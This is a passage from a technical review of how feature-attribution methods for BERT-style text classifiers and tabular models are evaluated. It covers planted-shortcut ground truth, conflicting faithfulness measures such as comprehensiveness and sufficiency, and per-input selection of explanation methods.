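| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The plain gradient had by far the strongest preference, and on ModernBERT it heavily favoured the first token. Preferences between periods and commas were much weaker, at 0.11 or less. Across all three artificial datasets, ModernBERT tended to be less biased than BERT towards positions and more biased towards particular symbols.

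Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that the method that differs most from the rest is also more likely to be unreliable. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, that method did have the strongest preference for certain positions. But the second most distant method, which is Integrated Gradients on BERT and LIME on ModernBERT, has the weakest preference of all six methods on that model, so a developer who kept discarding outliers would discard the least biased method second.

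An uneven spread also doesn't prove that the method is at fault. A network trained on random labels still computes something, and its output may really respond more to the first token. Kamp and colleagues argue that the methods would all show the same preference if it came only from the model. Because their preferences differ, at least some methods must add a bias of their own on this argument, but it doesn't identify which ones.

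They also trained the models to detect statements of cause and effect in real text. Each input joined three sentences of the same class, and the data included all six orders of every trio, so each sentence appeared equally often in each position. BERT's explanations tended to give more weight to the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. In texts with causal statements, the method that differed most from the others was again the most biased, but this time it was Integrated Gradients on BERT and Partition SHAP on ModernBERT. The plain gradient's poor results on punctuation thus did not predict which method to distrust on real sentences.

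### Ground truth from interventions on the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the correct attribution from the trained model itself, so it does not depend on whether the model has learned the intended rule. Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds with six parts, such as a beak and wings. They measure a part's importance by how much the model's output falls when they remove it, and they include birds with missing parts in the training data so that the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. They also convert the birds' outlines into time series. For tabular data with three features, they measure a feature's importance by how much the output falls when the feature's value drops by one hundredth of its range.

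The table shows the average similarity between attribution scores and ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match, for the methods tested on more than one kind of data. RISE masks random parts of the input and averages the model's responses.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
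| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different families of methods suit different kinds of data. The tabular result does not support this, because the test uses the effect of a tiny step, which is almost exactly the slope times the size of the step. The gradient therefore does well by construction, while Integrated Gradients does poorly because it measures the change from a baseline of zeros.

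On silhouettes, the gap between the best and worst methods is 0.09, which is small compared with the variation between images (a standard deviation of 0.43 for Integrated Gradients). A second measure, which tests whether a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, reverses the order of the methods. On this measure, LIME scores 0.93 and the plain gradient scores 0.50, the level expected by chance. The framework has no version for text.

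### From planted answers to a new input

These experiments are most convincing when a method fails. If attention gives low scores to the only words that determine the label, it should not be the only method used to find such words. The experiments can sometimes also show which of two disagreeing methods is right. In the BERT models with planted shortcuts, when gradient length and gradient times input ranked different tokens highest, gradient length was nearly always right.

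That result applies only to the planted tokens. An invented token that determines the label on its own is a much stronger signal than any word in most reviews, where the evidence is spread over several words that affect one another. In the three-word model, there is no single correct way of dividing the credit between "excellent" and "superb", so an experiment could not plant one. The plain gradient finds a strong shortcut in BERT and shows the strongest preference for certain positions when there is no signal. The signal in an ordinary review is somewhere between these extremes.

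None of the studies tests a rule for predicting which method will better explain a new input. Bastings and colleagues come closest, advising the use of the gradient's length to look for simple token combinations in BERT. But this rule depends only on the model and the suspected shortcut, so it assigns the same method to every input. Two properties of the input do seem to matter, since precision was mostly lower for longer texts and explanations were worse when a prediction depended on something missing from the input. These properties can be used to identify explanations that may be poor, but not to choose a better method.

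Planted data would be good for testing such a rule, because the correct attribution is known for every input. A researcher could record which method does best on each text, train a selector on those results and test it on a different kind of shortcut. For now, the most practical use is the "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues recommend. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a feature such as actors' names can plant a similar feature in a copy of the training data, train a second model and see which methods find it. The result applies only to the second model and that suspicion, so the developer has to repeat the exercise for each new suspicion.

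## Comparisons of the measures used in place of a correct answer

Without a planted answer, a developer has to compare attributions using a measure such as comprehensiveness or infidelity, so a rule for choosing a method can be no better than the measure it uses. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality and sorts the measures into 41 groups. Faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, is one of seven properties in its scheme. The catalogue helps a developer find a measure, but it doesn't settle which one to trust when two conflict.

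### Three measures with three different winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give conflict between measures a formal definition. Write $e \succ_F e'$ when measure $F$ scores explanation $e$ as more faithful than $e'$. Two measures $F$ and $F'$ are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, some input and some pair of explanations of the same output,

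$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e$$

One such case is enough, so the definition is about whether two measures can conflict, not how often they do.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to one another, using a single model with four features that are each present or absent. Its output is 20 when all four are present. The other outputs that matter are:

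| Features present | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

They compare three lists of scores, with the top two features as the rationale. Infidelity uses the deletion of one feature at a time.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
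|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each list scores best on one measure. The first list contains the leave-one-out scores, so it perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so they are the worst rationale by sufficiency. Deleting feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2 and deleting feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but deleting both lowers it by 19, so the third list scores best on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict doesn't require anything like negation. It comes from interactions between features, as in the three-word model.

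### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of faithfulness by three components:

$$\text{faithfulness}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the evaluator compares with the original, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores into one number. Eight published measures can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

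| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The scores predict the change in output | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with higher total scores cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Large fall | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features altered, one more at each step | Large falls | Mean |
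| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Top features altered | Large changes in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Small fall | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored, one more at each step | High output | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | All but the top features altered | Small changes | Mean |

Measures could conflict because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness, because they share an idea that leaves some choices open, or because they measure an agreed quantity with error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that open choices best explain the differences in the table. For example, the rationale "not bad" could mean that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. On this view, no measure is correct in general, and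 developers have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues apply this view to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

The argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which plainly test different claims. But the conclusion that the eight measures share one standard of accuracy follows partly from the conditions for including them. A measure fits the scheme only if it scores an explanation using the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, which excludes any measure based on the model's internal computation. The scheme also can't show whether a measure works well in practice.

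### Telling real attributions from random scores

A measure should at least be able to distinguish a real attribution from random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested this on BERT and on a convolutional network (CNN), each trained on SST, IMDb and AG News. For each model and dataset, they assembled 8,000 pairs. Each pair contained a list of random scores and a real attribution for the same text, produced by LIME, leave-one-out, the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. The table shows how often each measure rated the real attribution as more faithful, averaged over the datasets, and how many model runs it needed per text.

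| Measure | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Correlation between scores and output as words return, least important first | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Correlation between scores and the effect of single deletions | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Share of top words to delete before the predicted class changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class | 8% | 10% | 1 |

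The last measure does so badly because deleting one word seldom changes the predicted class, so most pairs tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do best and need little computation. Even so, comprehensiveness fails to pick the real attribution over noise in about a quarter of the pairs.

Some of those failures may be due to the attribution method rather than the measure. Chan and colleagues assume that a real method is very likely to beat random scores, but one version of the gradient they use averages its components, and in experiments by Bastings and colleagues this version found fewer than half of the planted words in BERT. Chan and colleagues also did not test how well the measures separate two real methods, which matters more to a developer and is probably harder. In their example sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well",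 sufficiency ranked LIME last of four methods and leave-one-out first, while the share of words to delete before the class changes ranked LIME first and leave-one-out last.

### Tests with a known order of quality

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested three measures on explanations of gradually decreasing quality. They started with the correct attributions for a logistic regression, the weight of each feature times its value, and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs. A good measure's score should worsen steadily as more attributions are shuffled. Only the area under an ablation curve did so. This measure alters features in order of importance and records how much the model's performance on the dataset falls. PGI did not change steadily, and a measure from topology barely changed until more than half of the attributions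 were in the wrong place.

Barr and colleagues then used the three measures to rank combinations of three attribution methods and four baselines, plus random scores, on five tabular datasets. They report little consensus, but for each dataset the ablation measure and PGI gave the same top three explanations in the same order. Those two measures differed only lower in the rankings, and only the topological measure gave different results at the top. It scores an explanation by its average distance from all the others, so it rewards similarity to the other explanations rather than faithfulness. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates were poor.

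The settings of a single measure can matter as much as the choice between measures. Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients on a dataset of emails with 57 features. A baseline of examples from the opposite class did best when PGI altered up to 11 top features, a baseline of training examples did best for 12 to 41, and a baseline of medians did best beyond that. They know of no theoretical reason to prefer any particular number of features. Changing the type of noise also changed the ranking of the baselines, and with Gaussian noise, random scores beat the median baseline at the setting they examined.

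### Measures that resemble a method

A measure can also favour a method because both use the same calculation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out to three types of model on 32 datasets. The table gives results on four of the paper's five measures for models with an F1 score (classification performance) between 70% and 75%, on inputs that all the models classified correctly.

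| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.84 |

The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the scores and the changes in output when the evaluator alters features one at a time. Leave-one-out computes its scores in nearly the same way, so its lead on this measure is weak evidence of its quality, as Pereira and colleagues recognise. Selectivity, which removes features cumulatively in order of importance, gives similar results for all the methods. The sensitivity measures track how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. LIME does well on them, but a method that gave every input the same scores would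 also do well.

### Rankings that change from image to image

Averages like these don't reveal whether a measure ranks the methods consistently on individual inputs. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They compared four attribution methods on 10,000 test images, and added an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using the network at all. To quantify consistency they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing:

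$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings for different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest alpha was 0.48, for a removal test that deleted the 100 highest-scored pixels one after another. Much of this consistency came from the edge detector's poor results. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37 when the test replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour and 0.13 when it used random colours.

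Tomsett and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-scored pixels first, so the output should fall slowly if the attribution is good. The edge detector was among the best here, probably because filling in plain areas of an image removes little information. An explanation that has nothing to do with the model can therefore score well on this test.

Tomsett and colleagues interpret the low alphas as a sign that the measures are unreliable. But the alphas would also be low if the measures were accurate and the best method differed from image to image, which is the assumption behind per-input selection. Their other results partly support the first interpretation. When they compared the two versions of the main removal test, which differ only in the replacement colour, the correlation across images was between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the attribution method. An accurate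 measure of one underlying property should not depend this much on the colour. All of these results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as a demonstration of what can go wrong.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the cost of avoiding them

The choice of what replaces a removed feature matters because removal often creates an input unlike anything in the training data. In the review "The film is not bad", deleting "not" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "bad" leaves "The film is not", which hardly anyone would write. Part of the leave-one-out score for "bad" may therefore reflect the model's response to a broken sentence rather than the loss of the word. Researchers have several ways to address this, each with drawbacks.

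**Removal with retraining** deletes the top features from every training example and trains a new model on what remains. If the method found the important features, the new model should be much less accurate. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled* that the evaluator has to retrain for each type of explanation. Comparing six methods at five levels of removal would take 30 training runs, as well as attributions for the whole training set. The new model can also learn from the positions of the gaps. If a method tends to remove the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, the model can infer the class from the gap's position, and its accuracy no longer reflects what the method removed. Tomsett and colleagues add that retraining evaluates a method as a whole, not individual explanations, so it can't help choose between two attributions of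 one review.

**Infilling** replaces a deleted word with one that a language model finds likely in that position. The result reads naturally, but the replacement may be the deleted word itself. If "not" is deleted from "The film is not bad", "not" is a likely replacement, and it would restore the original prediction and make the word look less important. In a text about New York, infilling after "New" would nearly always put "York" back. Averaging over ten replacements would require ten times as many classifier runs, plus the language model runs.

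**A separate evaluation model** avoids repeated retraining. Jethani and colleagues train one model to predict the label from inputs with random subsets of features masked. Once trained, it can evaluate any number of methods, as well as individual explanations. However, the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, and the model's predictions for some subsets may be poor. Because the evaluation model learns from the labels, its results show how well the selected features predict the label, which need not match how the original model uses them.

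**Fine-tuning on masked inputs** trains the original model further so that it can handle missing features. This requires access to the model's weights. The attributions then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original, so the developer should be willing to deploy the fine-tuned version.

### Label leakage

Jethani and colleagues identify another way a removal test can give a high score to a misleading explanation. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and most other methods score features for a particular class. Features that count against the class get low scores and are left out of the explanation, which can make the class look more likely than the full input does. In their example, a model gives a patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation omits "denies" from a note saying the patient denies chest pain, the chance may appear to be 80%.

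If a method explains the true label, its choice of features can leak that label to the evaluation model. Jethani and colleagues proved that the top features can then predict the label better, on average, than the whole input. They observed this with many of the methods they tested on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. Errors in the evaluation model could produce a similar effect, but methods that do not depend on a chosen class exceeded the full-input result by much less, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

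Explaining the predicted class instead of the true class prevents leakage of the true label on average. For a single input, however, the rationale can still give the predicted class a higher probability than the full input does, and ordinary sufficiency rewards this. Suppose a model gives a mixed review a 0.55 probability of being positive, but gives the words of praise alone 0.95. A rationale with only the praise has a sufficiency of 0.55 − 0.95 = −0.40. A rationale that also includes the main criticism and reproduces the 0.55 has a sufficiency of 0, which counts as worse. Chrysostomou and Aletras count negative values as zero, so both rationales would score 0, and the praise-only rationale would be neither rewarded nor penalized for the higher probability.

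Jethani and colleagues propose scoring a set of features by how closely it reproduces the predicted probabilities of all the classes. Their method, SHAP-KL, uses this score as the payoff when computing Shapley values. The practical benefit for text is unclear. On the discharge summaries, with the other methods explaining the predicted class, the average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −0.614 for LIME and −0.618 for SHAP-KL, with overlapping confidence intervals.

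### Evaluating explanations with real neighbours

Another approach avoids altered inputs altogether. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, are concerned with models that make similar predictions by different means, which together form a Rashomon set. They set out three principles for a measure of explanation quality:

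- **Local contextualization:** the best explanation should depend on the input.
- **Model relativism:** it should depend on the model, so that a model which works differently gets a different explanation.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** it should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

By their assessment, PGI violates the third principle because it alters inputs. Comparing an explanation with a fixed answer, such as the coefficients of a linear model, violates the first two. For example, any measure that checks only the order and signs of the features would give the same result for a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with 0.5 and 0.3.

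Their own measure, AXE, tests whether the top features are enough to recover the model's prediction from other real examples. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has diabetes, and an explanation names glucose and body mass index. AXE works as follows:

1. Keep only those two features for every patient in the dataset.
2. Find the $k$ patients whose values are closest to this patient's.
3. Predict the majority verdict that the model gave those neighbours.
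4. Check whether this matches the model's verdict for the patient.

A method's score is the share of patients for whom the predictions match. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to hide discrimination by discriminating on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. AXE detected the deception every time.

AXE tests whether features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. If "New" and "York" always occur together and the model uses only "New", an explanation that names "York" gets the same AXE score as one that names "New". Two models with identical predictions on the dataset would also get identical scores for any explanation, even if they relied on different features, so AXE satisfies model relativism only when the predictions differ somewhere. Two explanations of a single input will often tie, because the neighbours' prediction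 either matches the model's or doesn't. Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for tables, in which every row has the same columns. Applying it to text would require deciding what counts as the same feature in two reviews.

### Single inputs and averages

Averaging over a dataset can make a weak measure useful. Suppose a measure picks the better of two methods on 55% of inputs, with independent errors. For a single input, that is barely better than chance, but a majority vote over 100 inputs would pick the better method about 82% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 inputs more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging removes only random errors, however. If a measure favours leave-one-out because both delete one feature at a time, a larger dataset will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

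A removal test on a single input still shows how much the model's output changes without certain words. A moderator who only wants to know which deletion changes the output most might not need an attribution method, since an 18-word sentence has only 153 pairs of words and a program could test removing each pair.

A preference for one method on a single test is not enough to conclude that it explains this input more faithfully than another. The result may depend on the length of the rationale, and Jethani and colleagues describe a case where no ranking is best at every length. Two features together determine the output but are of little use separately, while a third alone nearly determines it. The third is the best single feature and the other two are the best pair, so any ranking must be wrong at one of the two lengths. A developer can check whether the preference holds with a different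 length, a different replacement for the missing words and a measure that tests a different claim. If the preference changes, the developer can still choose the attribution that answers the user's question, but has no grounds for calling it more faithful.

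## Experiments that select one method for each input

If a removal test can compare two attributions of the same review, a program can use it to choose the attribution that scores best among several. Chrysostomou and Aletras built such a program. They object to using a single method, rationale length and rationale type for a whole dataset, because the method that is best on average may be poor for a particular text.

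### The selection algorithm

Their pool contains six methods: raw attention, attention multiplied by its gradient (scaled attention), gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. For each input, the program does the following:

1. Score the tokens with all six methods.
2. Form one candidate rationale per method from its $k$ highest-scored tokens.
3. Mask each candidate in the text and run the model on what remains.
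4. Measure how far the model's output has moved from its output on the full text.
5. Keep the candidate that moved it furthest.

For the fourth step, their main results use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the list of class probabilities for the full text, $Q$ is the list for the masked text and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_y P_y \log \frac{P_y}{M_y}$$

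Removing "not" from the review "The film is not bad" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.04, while removing only "bad" lowers it to 0.40. The divergences from the original prediction are 0.35 and 0.09, so with $k = 1$ a method that ranks "not" first scores higher than one that ranks "bad" first.

The same rule can choose the length. For a given method, the program masks the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, and keeps the length with the largest divergence. With a limit of two, it would choose "not" over "not bad", because masking both words raises the probability back to 0.50 and lowers the divergence to 0.05. The rule can also choose between the $k$ best separate tokens and the best run of $k$ consecutive tokens.

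The program selects fewer words than the limit allows only when masking more would move the output back toward its original value. The rule does not otherwise favor short rationales.

Once the scores exist, choosing among the six methods at a fixed length takes only seven runs of the model: one on the full text and one per candidate. Computing the scores takes much longer, especially for LIME. Choosing the length as well adds many runs. For a 305-word text and a limit of 20%, the program has to test about 61 lengths per method, or 366 for all six. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore test lengths in steps of 2% of the text, which reduces this to about 60 runs. On their reading-comprehension dataset, the average time per text fell from 3.07 to 0.51 seconds, while comprehensiveness fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

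### Results on four datasets

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the program on film-review sentences (SST), news articles sorted by topic (AG News), questions about a passage (MultiRC) and abstracts of clinical trials (Evidence Inference). In Evidence Inference, the model predicts whether a treatment increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. They used BERT for SST and AG News, RoBERTa for MultiRC and SciBERT for Evidence Inference.

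They normalize both removal measures by the effect of blanking the entire text. If $p_0$ is the probability of the predicted class for an all-zero input, their definitions amount to

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus R})\big)}{p(\hat y \mid x) - p_0}, \qquad \text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid R)\big)}{p(\hat y \mid x) - p_0}$$

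so higher is better for both. The table compares the best single method with per-input selection, using separate top tokens and a fixed length.

| Dataset | Average words | Rationale length | Comprehensiveness, best fixed | Comprehensiveness, per input | Sufficiency, best fixed | Sufficiency, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 18 | 20% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| MultiRC | 305 | 20% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
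| AG News | 36 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Evidence Inference | 363 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Comprehensiveness rises on all four datasets, most of all on MultiRC. Sufficiency falls on three and rises on AG News.

When the program also chose the length and type for each input, comprehensiveness reached 0.69 on MultiRC and 0.88 on Evidence Inference. It stayed at 0.57 on SST and 0.41 on AG News. Choosing the length alone, with the method fixed, slightly lowered comprehensiveness on SST (from 0.54 to 0.52) and AG News (from 0.28 to 0.27). This is odd because the full length should be among the candidates. Rounding may be responsible, since 20% of an 18-word sentence is 3.6 words and one word more or less affects the score.

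Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested smaller pools of methods. On Evidence Inference, removing scaled attention from the pool lowered comprehensiveness from 0.84 to 0.70. A pool of only LIME and scaled attention reached 0.80, which is no better than the best single method. Including methods that did badly alone, such as raw attention on SST, still improved the result.

### Why comprehensiveness had to rise

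Besides the Jensen-Shannon divergence, Chrysostomou and Aletras tried three other ways of measuring the change in output. One of them is the fall in the predicted class's probability, which is comprehensiveness itself. Let $c_i(x)$ be the comprehensiveness of method $i$'s rationale for input $x$. If the program keeps the highest value for each of $m$ inputs, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} \max_i c_i(x) \;\ge\; \max_i \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} c_i(x)$$

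The left side is the average for per-input selection, and the right side is the average for the best fixed method. The inequality holds for any methods, including six lists of random numbers.

Selecting by Jensen-Shannon divergence differs little from selecting by comprehensiveness. With two classes, as in SST and MultiRC, the divergence grows as the predicted class's probability moves away from its original value in either direction. The two rules therefore pick the same rationale unless masking one of the candidates makes the predicted class more likely. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's comparison, the two rules gave average comprehensiveness within 0.01 of each other.

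The ablation is weak evidence for the same reason. Removing a method from the pool cannot raise the pool's highest score, so the fall in comprehensiveness was to be expected whether or not the methods were good.

How much this matters depends on what comprehensiveness is used for. If the developer wants only a large removal effect, the gain is real, because masking those words does change the output by that much. But then the attribution methods only suggest candidates, and a direct search for the most effective words should do better. If comprehensiveness is instead an imperfect sign of faithfulness, choosing the maximum favours candidates whose scores happen to be too high. Suppose six methods are equally faithful, and their comprehensiveness scores on a given input vary independently around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.10. Keeping the highest score would raise the reported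 average by about 0.13 without making any explanation more faithful. Real methods produce overlapping rationales, so the inflation would be smaller, but the reported gains on SST and Evidence Inference are only 0.03 and 0.04.

An experiment by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gives an idea of how well the best of many worthless candidates can score. They generated random rationales for BERT's predictions and kept the one with the best score, allowing each method about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. On the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, random search had an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, compared with 20.0 for LIME (lower is better). A pool of six offers far fewer chances of a lucky score than a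 thousand random draws, but picking the best score can reward luck in the same way.

### The case for the selection rule

Chrysostomou and Aletras base their selection on the explicit assumption that the most faithful rationale is the one whose removal changes the model's output most. Many earlier studies make the same assumption when they evaluate explanations. Anyone who accepts comprehensiveness, which measures this change, as a test of individual methods has little reason to reject it for choosing between them.

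The experiments also used the F1 score to measure how often the model keeps its original prediction after masking. Per-input selection lowered this score from 63 to 56 on SST and from 67 to 52 on MultiRC, so masking the selected rationales changed more predictions. This is weak support for per-input selection because the score is based on the same masked texts as the selection rule.

Sufficiency is better evidence because the program does not use it to choose a method. The selected rationales were significantly more sufficient than those from a single fixed method in 18 of 24 comparisons (six methods on each of four datasets). Chrysostomou and Aletras argue that selecting a method for each input protects a developer who does not know which method suits a new dataset. For example, LIME's rationales were more comprehensive than scaled attention's on MultiRC but less comprehensive on SST.

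A developer could get similar protection by trying all six methods on a sample of texts and keeping the best one. This requires running all six only once per dataset, whereas per-input selection requires running them on every new text. The rationales selected for each input had lower sufficiency than those from the best fixed method on three datasets. AG News is the exception and the paper's strongest result, because the selected rationales did better there even on the measure not used to choose them.

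Removal tests can also fail to distinguish between very different rationales. In one abstract, a treatment improved scores at three and six months but made no difference at twelve. The model wrongly answered that the twelve-month scores had increased. The fixed-length rationale included the statement about twelve months, but a shorter rationale chosen for that input left it out. Both scored a perfect 1.0 on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Chrysostomou and Aletras prefer the shorter one because it fits the model's mistake better, but this is a judgement of plausibility.

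### Removal tests on the three-word model

The selection can be worked through by hand for the three-word model, $f(a,b,c) = \min(1, a+b) + 0.3c$. The gradient and leave-one-out rank "decent" ($c$) first, with "excellent" ($a$) and "superb" ($b$) tied for second. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients rank "excellent" and "superb" first. In the table, ties go to "excellent", and sufficiency is simply the fall in output, so lower is better.

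| $k$ | Ranking | Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient | "decent" | **0.3** | 1.0 |
| 1 | Shapley | "excellent" | 0 | **0.3** |
| 2 | Gradient | "decent", "excellent" | 0.3 | **0** |
| 2 | Shapley | "excellent", "superb" | **1.0** | 0.3 |

When only the top-ranked word is tested, comprehensiveness selects the gradient ranking, because removing "excellent" doesn't change the output while "superb" remains. Sufficiency selects the Shapley ranking, because "excellent" alone keeps 1.0 of the original 1.3 points. When the top two words are tested, both choices reverse. Comprehensiveness selects the Shapley ranking, because removing both strong words lowers the output by 1.0. Sufficiency selects the gradient ranking, because "decent" and "excellent" together reproduce the whole output.

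The four results contain no noise or estimation error. When a program selects a method for this input, its choice depends on how many words the developer wants to display and on whether the developer asks which words are necessary for the prediction or which are sufficient. Letting the program choose the length does not solve the problem, because its choice then depends on the limit. It returns "decent" with a limit of one word, the two strong words with a limit of two, and the entire input with a limit of three.

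### Searching for the words directly

Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* extends selection by removal effect to a search that needs no attribution method. If a measure defines a good explanation, a program can search directly for the explanation that scores best on it. Zhou and Shah search for the word ordering that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with both measures averaged over every possible rationale length.

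A 19-word sentence has far too many orderings to try them all, so the program uses beam search. It tries each word in first place and keeps the 100 best partial orderings. It then extends each one by every remaining word, keeps the 100 best again, and continues until it has placed all the words. The tests used a RoBERTa model trained on SST. The last column below gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, averaged over six experiments with planted words or sentences.

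| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words to remove before the class changes | Planted words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25% | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28% | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36% | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 40% | 0.62 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 41% | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 55% | 0.65 |
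| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72% | 0.20 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.8 for LIME. When it kept only one partial ordering at each step, it took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on both target measures.

Zhou and Shah checked in several ways for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. The search also did best on a measure it had not optimized, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes. But it did worse than LIME on the correlation between the scores and the effects of single deletions (0.44 against 0.53). They then added random noise to the orderings, reasoning that a ranking that exploited quirks of particular word combinations would score much worse. The search results declined slightly faster than the others on some measures but stayed ahead even with heavy noise.

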